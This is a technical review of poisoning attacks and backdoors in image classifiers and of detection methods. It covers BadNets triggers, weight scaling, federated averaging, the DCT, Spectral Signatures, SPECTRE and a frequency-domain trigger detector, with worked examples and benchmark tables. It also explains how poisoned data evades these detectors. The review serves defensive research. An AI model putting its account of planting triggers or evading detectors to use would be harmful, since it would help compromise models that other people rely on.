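# Frequency-domain analysis for detecting poisoned training data and poisoned models

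## Poisoned training data and the discrete cosine transform

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone tampers with a model's training examples so that the model misbehaves. A poisoned photograph may differ from a clean one by only a small patch of pixels, and a model trained on it may still do well on every ordinary test. Some researchers look for traces of such attacks with a transform from signal processing that rewrites a list or grid of numbers as a sum of waves, which separates smooth variation from rapid variation. They have applied it to training images, to a model's responses to those images, and to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They hope that tampering which is hard to see in raw pixels or weights will be easier to detect after the transform.

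### Backdoors and untargeted poisoning

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a set of 8,612 images of U.S. traffic signs to train a network to distinguish stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied stop-sign images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. They then trained the network on the clean images and these altered images, called poisoned samples, together. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on all the examples, and the square is the only difference between stop signs labelled "stop" and those labelled "speed limit". The network therefore learns to classify traffic signs, but also to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. This hidden rule is a backdoor, and the square is its trigger.

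The backdoored network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who checked only the average would have little reason to suspect it. Accuracy on some classes changed more, falling from 88.3% to 82.9% on clean speed-limit signs and rising on warning signs. The trigger also worked outside the dataset when Gu and his co-authors stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

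An attacker does not have to change the labels. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, separates "dirty-label" attacks like the one above from "clean-label" attacks, which add a trigger but keep the correct label. A defender who only checks whether labels match images will miss clean-label attacks.

Untargeted poisoning is meant to lower the model's accuracy on everything. *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) measured the damage in a setting where many participants train one model together and 49% of them are malicious. When the malicious participants changed training labels at random and the model had no defense, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, dropped from 77.3% to 35.8%. An ordinary accuracy test reveals a drop that large, but not who caused it. Gu and colleagues use "untargeted" differently, to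 describe a backdoor whose trigger can produce any wrong answer.

An attacker can also edit a model's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. Gu and colleagues also edited weights. They found neurons in their traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by a constant. A second party then retrained the network's last layers on clean Swedish signs. Without the multiplier, the retrained network's accuracy was 61.6% on Swedish signs with the trigger and 74.9% on clean ones. With a multiplier of 20, these figures fell to 45.1% and 68.3%. Poisoned samples leave evidence in both the dataset and the model, but when an attacker edits the weights directly, there may be no poisoned samples to find.

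### Who holds the data

In centralised training, one party gathers all the data in one place before training the model on it. The data may come from strangers, as when a company downloads a public dataset, but that party can still inspect any example, run it through the model and discard it if it looks wrong.

Federated learning gives this up in exchange for privacy. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for data such as photographs and typed messages on phones. The phones, or clients, keep their data, and a server coordinates them in rounds. At the start of a round the server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains that model for a while on its own data and sends back a client update, meaning its new weights or the change in its weights. The server then combines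 the updates by federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the weights that client $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on that client, and $n$ is the total over the $K$ participating clients. A client with 600 of 1,000 examples contributes 60% of the new model. The server never sees the examples, and the formula includes no check that a client trained honestly. Fereidooni and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who controls fewer than half the clients and can alter both their data and the weights they send.

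### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) takes a row of $N$ numbers $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, for instance the brightness of $N$ neighbouring pixels, and returns $N$ coefficients $X_0, \dots, X_{N-1}$. Several versions exist. The usual one, the DCT-II with orthonormal scaling, is

$$X_k = a_k \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} x_j \cos\!\left[\frac{k\pi}{N}\left(j+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right], \qquad a_0 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}}, \quad a_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}} \ \text{ for } k \ge 1.$$

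Each coefficient measures how much of one cosine wave the row contains. For $k=0$ the wave is flat, so $X_0$ is proportional to the average of the row. Wave number $k$ goes through $k$ half-cycles from one end of the row to the other. The coefficients with small $k$ (the low-frequency coefficients) therefore measure slow variation along the row, and those with large $k$ (the high-frequency coefficients) measure rapid variation. For an image or any other grid, one transforms every row and then every column of the result.

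The row (1, 2, 3, 4), four pixels that brighten steadily, is small enough to transform by hand. Each coefficient is the sum of four products, each a pixel value times its wave's weight at that pixel.

| $k$ | Weights of the wave on the four pixels | Coefficient | Coefficient squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 5.00 | 25.000 |
| 1 | 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 | −2.23 | 4.975 |
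| 2 | 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27 | −0.16 | 0.025 |

The squares of the pixel values add up to 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, which engineers call the energy of the row. The squares of the coefficients also add up to 30, but the first two coefficients account for 29.975 of it. Truncation takes advantage of this concentration by keeping some of the coefficients, usually the low-frequency ones, and leaving out the rest. Rebuilding the row from only the first two coefficients gives about (1.04, 1.90, 3.10, 3.96), which is close to the original and takes half the storage.

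Most of the later arguments rely on three properties of the transform, the first of which is linearity. The DCT of a sum is the sum of the DCTs. When someone pastes a square over part of an image, the coefficients therefore change by exactly the DCT of the difference between the new pixels and the ones they cover, and a small square with sharp edges contains a lot of rapid variation. Linearity also applies to model weights, so the DCT of a federated average equals the weighted average of the clients' DCTs.

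The transform is also invertible. According to the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, the orthonormal DCT-III is the exact inverse of the orthonormal DCT-II. The full set of coefficients therefore contains the same information as the original row, and information is lost only if the set is truncated.

Lastly, the orthonormal DCT preserves lengths and angles. One can write it as multiplication by a matrix $C$ whose rows are the waves in the table, and these rows have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, so $C^{\mathsf T}C$ is the identity matrix. For any two vectors $x$ and $y$ it follows that

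$$(Cx)\cdot(Cy) = x^{\mathsf T} C^{\mathsf T} C\, y = x \cdot y.$$

Setting $y = x$ explains why both energies in the example came to 30. The same identity means that the orthonormal DCT preserves cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The distance can change only if some coefficients are dropped or reweighted. SciPy leaves out the orthonormal factors by default, which makes the first coefficient too large relative to the others by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and changes the angles.

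### Why natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies

The energy concentrates in low frequencies because neighbouring pixels are similar, not because the formula favours those frequencies. A fast wave gives adjacent pixels weights of opposite sign, so when the pixels are nearly equal, the products nearly cancel. If the same four pixel values come in the order (1, 4, 2, 3), the coefficients are about 5, −0.77, −1 and −1.85. The average and the total energy of 30 are unchanged, but the fastest wave now accounts for 3.41 of that energy, up from 0.025.

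In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually nearly equal, since most of a picture consists of surfaces on which brightness changes gradually between scattered edges. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, plotted pairs of pixel intensities at three separations and found a strong correlation between close neighbours that weakens with distance. Strang (1999), in *The Discrete Cosine Transform*, explains that the transform's inventors, in 1974, studied signals in which the correlation between entries $j$ and $k$ is $\rho^{|j-k|}$, with $\rho$ near 1. The ideal waves for compressing these signals depend on $\rho$, but the transform's cosine waves are close to ideal and are the same for every $\rho$. The JPEG format for compressing photographs applies the transform to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.

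Averaged over many photographs, power at spatial frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. Both *Natural image statistics for mouse vision* and *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) take this rule from earlier studies. Single scenes can differ greatly from the average. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* reports two scenes in which amplitude, the square root of power, falls with slopes of −0.20 and −1.74 on logarithmic axes, where the $1/f^2$ rule would give −1. (These slopes are for light as absorbed by melanopsin, a pigment in the eye.) A clean picture of fine texture can therefore have strong high-frequency coefficients, and a defender who treats those as a sign of tampering will sometimes be wrong.

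### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate, which Fereidooni and colleagues call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. In the traffic-sign example it was 90.3%. The rate can be above zero even for a model without a backdoor. One attack that Fereidooni's group tested puts the trigger on every test image and uses "ship" as the target, although about a tenth of the images show ships. An unattacked model scored 9.9% on this test, mostly by classifying ships correctly. A success rate of about 10% after a defence would therefore mean that the backdoor was gone.

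The two basic measures of a detector are its detection rate, the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean items it flags. Neither is enough alone, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Because poisoned items are usually rare, even a seemingly low false positive rate can mean that most flagged items are clean. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, and a detector has a 98% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. It flags 490 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones, so about five out of six flagged images are clean. In federated learning, the items are client updates, and a false positive means the server ignores an honest participant.

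Published figures also depend heavily on the test conditions. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences in their survey had been tested on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the much harder ImageNet-1K. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, the effectiveness of a defence varied substantially with the set-up. They also argue that papers include too little information about how defences behave when there is no attack.

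### Two meanings of "spectral" and three things to transform

The word "spectral" covers two largely unrelated families of defence. One works with frequencies, as the DCT does. The other takes its name from linear algebra and works with singular values. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) belongs to the second family, as does *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code. Both apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the features that a trained model computes for each example. SVD finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Shuffling the entries of all the vectors in the same way does not change the singular values, whereas DCT coefficients depend on which entries are neighbours.

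Frequency-domain methods differ in what they transform, which determines what the defender needs. Zeng and colleagues transform the samples themselves, so the defender needs the images but not access to the suspect model. Other methods transform the model's response to each sample, so the defender needs both the samples and the model. Fereidooni and colleagues transform the weights that clients send in federated learning, partly because of spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying functions of the input before rapidly varying ones. The server receives only these weights, so this is the only one of the three approaches it can use without asking clients for their data.

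## Finding poisoned samples by singular values of learned features

Tran, Li and Mądry published *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* in 2018, when almost no countermeasures to backdoors existed. In their setting, the attacker can tamper with the training data, but the defender trains the model and so has access to it and to every training image and label.

The attacker's target class contains both images that belong there and poisoned images relabelled from another class. In raw pixels the two groups overlap, because images within a class, such as photographs of birds, already differ greatly from one another. But the trigger alone is enough to predict a poisoned image's label, so training pushes the network to respond strongly to the trigger. As a result, the network's features, the numbers that one of its late layers computes for each image, tend to separate the poisoned images from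 the clean ones. When Tran and his co-authors applied their method directly to pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

### The Spectral Signatures algorithm

The defender first trains a network on the whole suspect dataset and then examines one label at a time. Let $R(x_i)$ be the feature vector of example $x_i$, and $\hat R$ the average of these vectors over all the examples with that label. The defender subtracts $\hat R$ from each vector and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $M$. SVD gives the unit vector $v$ along which the rows vary most, called the top right singular vector. Each example then gets an outlier score, the square of its projection onto that direction:

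$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If there are at most $\varepsilon$ poisoned examples, the defender removes the $1.5\,\varepsilon$ examples with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

The algorithm discards a lot of clean data. At least a third of the examples it removes are clean, and it repeats the removal for every label. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images each, so a defender who allows for 500 poisoned images discards 7,500 of the 50,000 images.

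### When the method provably works

The theory treats $\varepsilon$ as a share of the class, below one half, rather than a count. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average features of the clean and the poisoned examples, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran, Li and Mądry prove that the top direction separates the groups if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

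"Separates" means that, for some threshold along $v$, less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples lie beyond the threshold and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples lie within it.

The proof starts from the covariance of the whole class. With $\Delta = \mu_D-\mu_W$, it is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\mathsf T},$$

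where $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the covariances of the two groups. The first two terms together add at most $\sigma^2$ to the variance in any direction. The last term adds variance only along the line between the two averages. If the averages are far enough apart, this term dominates, and the direction of greatest variance has to lie close to that line. Under the condition above, at least two thirds of the squared distance between the averages falls along $v$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, then gives the threshold.

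Rare poison is harder to find because $\varepsilon$ is in the denominator. The averages must be about 7.7$\sigma$ apart when 10% of a class is poisoned, and about 24.5$\sigma$ apart when 1% is.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the real features probably did not meet it. When Tran's group added planes labelled "bird" to the bird class, the average feature vector moved by 6.2. If 500 of the 5,500 images were planes, the averages for planes and birds were 11 times that distance apart, or about 68, and the squared distance was about 4,600. The largest singular value of the clean birds was 1,194, so the condition requires a squared distance of about 18,800. The method still succeeded on these attacks, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why the method can work than for predicting when it will.

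### Results on CIFAR-10

The attacks used a single pixel, a small X or a small L as the trigger. Each attack added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, which is 5% or 10% of the class but only about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the baseline rate at which a network trained on clean data assigns the attacker's label to the same triggered images.

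| Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

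Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. The weakest backdoor left the most poisoned images behind (57), perhaps because the features separate only as far as the network has learned the trigger. Those images did little harm because they were too few to plant the backdoor again. A detector can therefore remove a backdoor without finding every poisoned image.

One experiment merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and added poisoned cars to it, to test whether a varied class would hide the poison. The method found every poisoned car in all eight reported runs.

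### SPECTRE and low poisoning rates

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong et al., 2021) retested Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10 with trucks labelled "deer". With 500 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the defence worked as before. With 250 it failed, although Tran's group had succeeded with that number on other triggers and classes. With 125, attack success rose from 62.7% to 83.4% because the defence had removed clean images and left the poisoned ones.

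In these cases, the top direction does not separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. Deer photographs vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the poison, and a small group of poisoned images adds little variance. Suppose the clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the class is poisoned and sits 5 units away in the second direction. The variance is then 100 in the first direction and only about 2.2 in the second, so the Spectral Signatures score, which uses only the top direction, misses the poison.

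SPECTRE whitens the features, which means rescaling them so that the clean data vary equally in every direction. In the example, this divides values along the first direction by 10. The clean variance is now 1 in both directions, and the poison raises the variance in the second to 2.2, making it the top direction.

Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean data, which the defender cannot compute directly without knowing which images are clean. Estimating them from the whole class in the ordinary way includes the poisoned images, which partly cancels the signal. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, designed to stay close to the clean values when a known share of the data is corrupt. The estimator's guarantee assumes that the clean data follow a Gaussian distribution, and the number of samples it needs grows with the square of the number of features. About 5,000 images per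 class are too few for 4,096 features, so SPECTRE first uses SVD to reduce the features to $k$ dimensions. It tries many values of $k$ and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score after whitening.

The outlier score is new as well. If $\tilde h_i$ is the whitened feature vector of example $i$ and $\tilde\Sigma$ the covariance of all the whitened vectors, then

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\mathsf T} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right).$$

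Clean data alone would make $\tilde\Sigma$ close to the identity matrix $I$, so $Q$ gives extra weight to the directions with more variance than clean data should have. With $\alpha = 0$ all directions count equally, and as $\alpha$ approaches infinity only the top one counts. The experiments use $\alpha = 4$. On an attack with 500 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, this setting left no poisoned images in the data, while a score based on the top direction alone left 118.

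In fifteen attacks with pixel or wave triggers, SPECTRE reduced attack success to 0.4% or less every time, while Spectral Signatures did so only once. The table shows attack success after retraining for six of these attacks. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned image contains one of three trigger pixels, and the attacker uses all three at test time. The wave trigger is a faint periodic pattern over the whole image.

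| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Wave | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Wave | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% |

In one clean-label attack, SPECTRE and Spectral Signatures both removed all the poison when there were 250 poisoned images. With 62, which were still enough for an attack success rate of 85.6%, SPECTRE removed all of them and Spectral Signatures removed none.

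Hayase and colleagues also tested how much the robust estimate contributes. On the wave trigger with 250 poisoned images, their method removed 2 without whitening, 105 with whitening by the ordinary covariance, and 248 with whitening by the robust covariance. A later paper, *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, gives what it describes as the first theoretical justification for robust covariance filtering, in a simplified setting.

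### What the defender has to know

Both methods need an estimate of how much poison there is. Hayase's group report that SPECTRE is not sensitive to the exact number of images removed, but neither algorithm includes a step for concluding that a dataset is clean, so both remove images given any positive estimate. Even a good estimate is not always enough. In tests on a code-completion model, *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) found that catching 80% of one attack's poisoned samples with Spectral Signatures meant discarding the top-scoring 60% of the training data.

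The attacker can also make poisoned and clean features harder to separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes the method as most natural when poisoned examples share a feature direction that clean examples of the class lack. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images whose features lie close to those of the target class. For most pairs of classes, Spectral Signatures found none of these images, even when given the class to search.

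The defender needs the training samples, their labels and access to the internals of a model trained on them, which a server in federated learning does not have. Hayase and colleagues leave a federated version of SPECTRE to future work.

### How the methods perform in later tests

Spectral Signatures did badly in the large comparison by Abad and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each, average attack success after the defence was 41.4% when 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, 63.5% at 1%, 79.6% at 5% and 95.3% at 20%. These figures average about 70%, compared with roughly 74% for the same attacks with no defence. On ImageNet-1K, attack success was at least 83.5% at every rate they could test, and accuracy on clean images fell to about 15%. Even with no attack, the defence lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from about 80% to 69.1%.

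These results make the method look worse than it is, partly because Abad's group used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably understates some defences. The poisoning rates are also percentages of the whole dataset. On CIFAR-100, 1% is 500 images, so an attacker who gives them all the same label adds as many poisoned images to that class as it has clean ones. At 5%, the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones five to one, so the clean images are the outliers, whereas the theory assumes that the poisoned images are the minority.

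SPECTRE has the same difficulty. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave it the target class and the exact number of poisoned images, but its average detection rate was still only 86.0% over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. Over nine attacks on each dataset, the average was 65.6% on CIFAR-100 and 66.1% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. SPECTRE was a baseline for the paper's own detector, which averaged more than 99.5% but needs about 30 trusted clean images per class, while SPECTRE needs none.

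Some of SPECTRE's better figures in that comparison are also misleading. Against the BadNets patch at a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100, it detected 82.8% of the poisoned images with a false positive rate of 0.9%. These rates imply that it flagged about 2,500 images. The target class has about 2,500 poisoned images and 500 clean ones, so picking 2,500 images from that class at random would also catch about 83% of the poisoned images. The false positive rate looks low only because it counts the clean images in all 100 classes. SPECTRE flagged more than four fifths of the clean images in the target class.

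SPECTRE performed much better when the poison was a small part of a large class. At a 1% rate on CIFAR-10, which is 500 poisoned images beside 5,000 clean ones, it found 94.8% of the BadNets images and 99.8% of those with a blended pattern. It found only 83.4% in Adap-Blend, which is designed to reduce the separation between features. Yang and colleagues did not test Spectral Signatures, so the two recent comparisons do not show how much of SPECTRE's original advantage remains.

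### Why singular values are not frequencies

The "spectrum" in Spectral Signatures is the set of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the squared singular values of $M$ up to a constant factor. Each eigenvalue measures how much the examples vary along one direction, not how quickly values change from one entry to the next.

Reordering the features makes the difference clear. Write the SVD as $M = USV^{\mathsf T}$, where $S$ contains the singular values, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix that puts the columns of $M$ in a new order. Then

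$$MP = U S\,(P^{\mathsf T}V)^{\mathsf T}.$$

Reordering the features leaves the singular values in $S$ unchanged and reorders the entries of each singular vector in the same way. The outlier scores also stay the same, because $(MP)(P^{\mathsf T}v) = Mv$. DCT coefficients do change, as they did in the earlier example when the four pixels were reordered.

The same algebra shows that a DCT by itself would add nothing to these detectors. The orthonormal DCT matrix $C$ satisfies $C^{\mathsf T}C = I$, so transforming every feature vector turns $M$ into $MC^{\mathsf T}$ and $v$ into $Cv$, and again $(MC^{\mathsf T})(Cv) = Mv$. Every example keeps its Spectral Signatures score. Dropping some coefficients could change the scores, but it would help only if the trigger's trace were concentrated in the coefficients that remain. There is little reason to expect that when the numbering of a layer's units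 is arbitrary. An image's pixels, by contrast, have a meaningful order that a pasted trigger can disturb.

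## Detecting triggers in the frequency spectrum of images

Many triggers make neighbouring pixels differ sharply, which raises an image's high-frequency coefficients. Zeng and colleagues used this effect to build a detector that transforms each image into the frequency domain and classifies the coefficients as clean or tampered with.

They first compared the average DCT coefficients of 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with those of images carrying each of seven published triggers. For PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures, they used 1,000 images and six triggers. Every trigger added strong high-frequency components that the clean averages lacked, and two sets of traffic-sign photographs gave similar results. These averages don't show how much individual images vary, though, and a detector has to judge each image separately.

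### Why triggers leave high-frequency traces

In the row (1, 2, 3, 4) from the earlier example, the two highest coefficients account for only about 0.1% of the energy. Suppose an attacker adds the patch (0, 0, 4, 0), which brightens the third pixel and turns the row into (1, 2, 7, 4).

| $k$ | Original row | Patch | Patched row | Patched row, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 7.00 | 49.00 |
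| 1 | −2.23 | −1.08 | −3.31 | 10.97 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | −0.16 | 2.61 | 2.45 | 6.03 |

Because the transform is linear, each coefficient of the patched row is the sum of the matching coefficients of the original row and the patch. The total energy rises from 30 to 70, and the two highest-frequency coefficients account for 10.03 of it, or 14%. The patch alone has about two thirds of its energy in those two coefficients. A pattern that starts and stops abruptly needs fast waves to represent it, so a pattern confined to a few pixels always has energy at high frequencies.

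Four of the triggers that Zeng and colleagues examined are local: the white square from BadNets, a square from a later attack called Trojan, a small natural picture pasted into the image, and a perturbation that changes only a limited number of pixels. A white square changes a pale sky much less than a dark road, which may be why it was the hardest of these triggers to detect.

All these patches were digital, with perfectly sharp edges. When a camera photographs a real sticker, like the Post-it note in the BadNets experiment, the lens softens its edges as much as any others in the scene. The tests include no photographed triggers, so they do not show whether the detector would catch one.

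Some triggers cover most or all of the image. The Trojan watermark is unrelated to the picture beneath it, so brightness changes abruptly at the edges of its strokes. Another trigger faintly perturbs every pixel, with a limit on the total size of the perturbation, which consists mostly of rapid variation across the image.

The Blend attack mixes a faint copy of a second picture into the image. Zeng and colleagues say this leaves a trace in the spectrum because combining two unrelated images makes neighbouring pixels differ more. That explanation seems incomplete, because the frequency transform is linear, so blending adds a scaled copy of the second picture's coefficients to those of the first. If the pictures are unrelated and power falls as $1/f^2$ in both, then on average it also falls as $1/f^2$ in the blend, and the share of energy at high frequencies hardly changes. The trace probably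 comes more from the particular picture used, Hello Kitty, a cartoon character with hard outlines. A blend with a softly lit photograph should be harder to detect.

The last trigger is a facial feature, such as a smile, that the attacker adds with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator. A GAN turns a short list of numbers into a full image by enlarging it in steps. One way to enlarge a row is to insert zeros between the pixels and then smooth the result with learned filters. Inserting zeros turns the flat row (2, 2) into (2, 0, 2, 0), which has 43% of its energy in the fastest wave. If the filters don't fully smooth out this pattern, a high-frequency trace remains in the image.

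Research on fake images has since found such traces in many generators. *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025) computed average spectra with the Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT, and found irregular high-frequency components in images from both GANs and newer diffusion models, while real photographs had smooth spectra. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) found that each generator's spectrum had peaks at positions specific to that generator. Fainter peaks also appeared in real photographs that had only passed through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the component that compresses and rebuilds images.

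These findings make generator traces a poor sign of poisoning. A dataset collected from the web may contain many images generated or retouched with such tools for harmless reasons, and a detector that treats the traces as evidence of a trigger would flag those images too.

### Training a detector without real triggers

The defender starts with a set of images known to be clean and makes an altered version of each. There are five kinds of random alteration:

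- a white rectangle of random size in a random place
- a rectangle of random size and colour
- Gaussian noise over the whole image
- shadows of random shape
- a faint copy of another image from the same dataset

The defender then applies the DCT to each whole image, which gives a grid of coefficients the same size as the image, and trains a classifier to distinguish the grids of clean images from those of altered ones. For CIFAR-10, the classifier was a network with six convolutional layers, trained on 50,000 clean and 50,000 altered images. For the larger PubFig images, a linear classifier was enough.

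None of the test triggers appeared in training, so Zeng and colleagues describe the detector as needing no prior knowledge of the attack. However, they chose training alterations that follow the same general methods as known attacks. A random white rectangle closely resembles the BadNets square, and a faint copy of another image closely resembles the Blend trigger. Good results on the test triggers show that the detector generalises from one pasted or blended pattern to another. They are weaker evidence that it detects triggers made in other ways, such as by slightly warping the image.

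The detector can screen a dataset before training or reject suspicious inputs once a model is in use. Rejecting inputs also works against an attacker who edited the model's weights directly, since the attacker still has to add the trigger to an input to activate the backdoor.

### Detection rates and the pixel comparison

Each test set was half clean and half triggered images. The table shows detection rates for the DCT detector and a comparison detector that worked on pixels. GTSRB is a set of German traffic sign images.

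| Trigger | CIFAR-10, DCT | CIFAR-10, pixels | GTSRB, DCT | GTSRB, pixels | PubFig, DCT | PubFig, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 90.5% | 1.4% | 92.6% | 17.4% | 96.9% | 72.3% |
| Trojan square | 99.8% | 12.6% | 99.9% | 16.9% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Trojan watermark | 99.99% | 72.2% | 100% | 31.5% | 100% | 72.4% |
| Pasted natural picture | 99.6% | 10.2% | 95.0% | 18.2% | 100% | 87.9% |
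| Blended cartoon | 96.3% | 30.9% | 99.4% | 69.9% | 100% | 91.8% |
| Faint change to every pixel | 99.99% | 56.5% | 100% | 84.7% | – | – |
| Change to a few pixels | 100% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 16.6% | – | – |
| Generated facial feature | – | – | – | – | 100% | 68.3% |

The DCT detector averages 98.5% over the 20 combinations of trigger and dataset, which is the figure in Zeng and colleagues' abstract. The pixel detector averages 45.7%.

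They report overall accuracy instead of false positive rates, but one can work out the latter. On a test set that is half clean, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that the detector correctly leaves alone, so

$$\text{false positive rate} = 1 + \text{detection rate} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

For the white square on CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 90.50% and the accuracy 94.10%, which gives a false positive rate of 2.3%. The same calculation gives about 12% on GTSRB. On PubFig, it gives 1.4% for every trigger except the generated facial feature, for which the rate is 12%. On PubFig, the pixel detector flagged 79% of the triggered images on average, but also about 67% of the clean ones.

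The size of the gap between the two detectors is surprising, because the DCT is invertible and so adds no information. For a linear classifier, the case is even clearer. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and since the orthonormal DCT is multiplication by a matrix $C$, any weighted sum of the coefficients is also a weighted sum of the pixels:

$$w \cdot (Cx) = (C^{\mathsf T}w)\cdot x.$$

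A linear classifier on pixels could therefore make the same decisions as one on DCT coefficients. If the PubFig comparison used the same linear model for both, the difference must come from how easily training finds good weights for each kind of input, or from some further rescaling of the coefficients. A convolutional network is different because its small filters combine neighbouring entries of the grid, which after the transform are neighbouring frequencies instead of neighbouring pixels. The comparison shows only that the transform makes the task easier for these particular classifiers, and other methods that work on pixels may still detect the traces.

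### Model size and image width

On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues also tried smaller classifiers. Every classifier they tried detected at least 99% of the images containing the Trojan square, the watermark, the pasted natural picture or the faint change to every pixel. The other two triggers in this test were harder to detect. The last column of the table is calculated with the formula above.

| Classifier | Parameters | Accuracy on training data | White square detected | Few changed pixels detected | False positive rate |
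|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6,146 | 83.4% | 28.4% | 50.0% | 21% |
| One hidden layer | 393,602 | 88.2% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 12% |
| 3 convolutional layers, narrow | 10,214 | 95.6% | 72.9% | 47.0% | 6% |
| 3 convolutional layers, wide | 109,718 | 98.4% | 75.4% | 97.8% | 3% |
| 5 convolutional layers | 278,870 | 98.6% | 77.3% | 82.6% | 3% |
| 6 convolutional layers | 292,002 | 98.6% | 90.5% | 100% | 2% |

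The type of network mattered more than the number of parameters. The narrow convolutional network detected more than three times as many white squares as the network with one hidden layer, which had almost 40 times as many parameters.

The last two rows raise a problem with the main result, because real triggers influenced the detector's design even though it was not trained on any. Zeng and colleagues chose six layers because this was the smallest network that did well against every attack they tested. Adding the sixth layer increased accuracy on the training data by only 0.06 percentage points, but it raised detection of the white square from 77.3% to 90.5%. A defender who has only clean and randomly altered images would see almost no difference between five layers and six. With five, the average detection rate over these six triggers would have been 93.2% instead of 98.3%.

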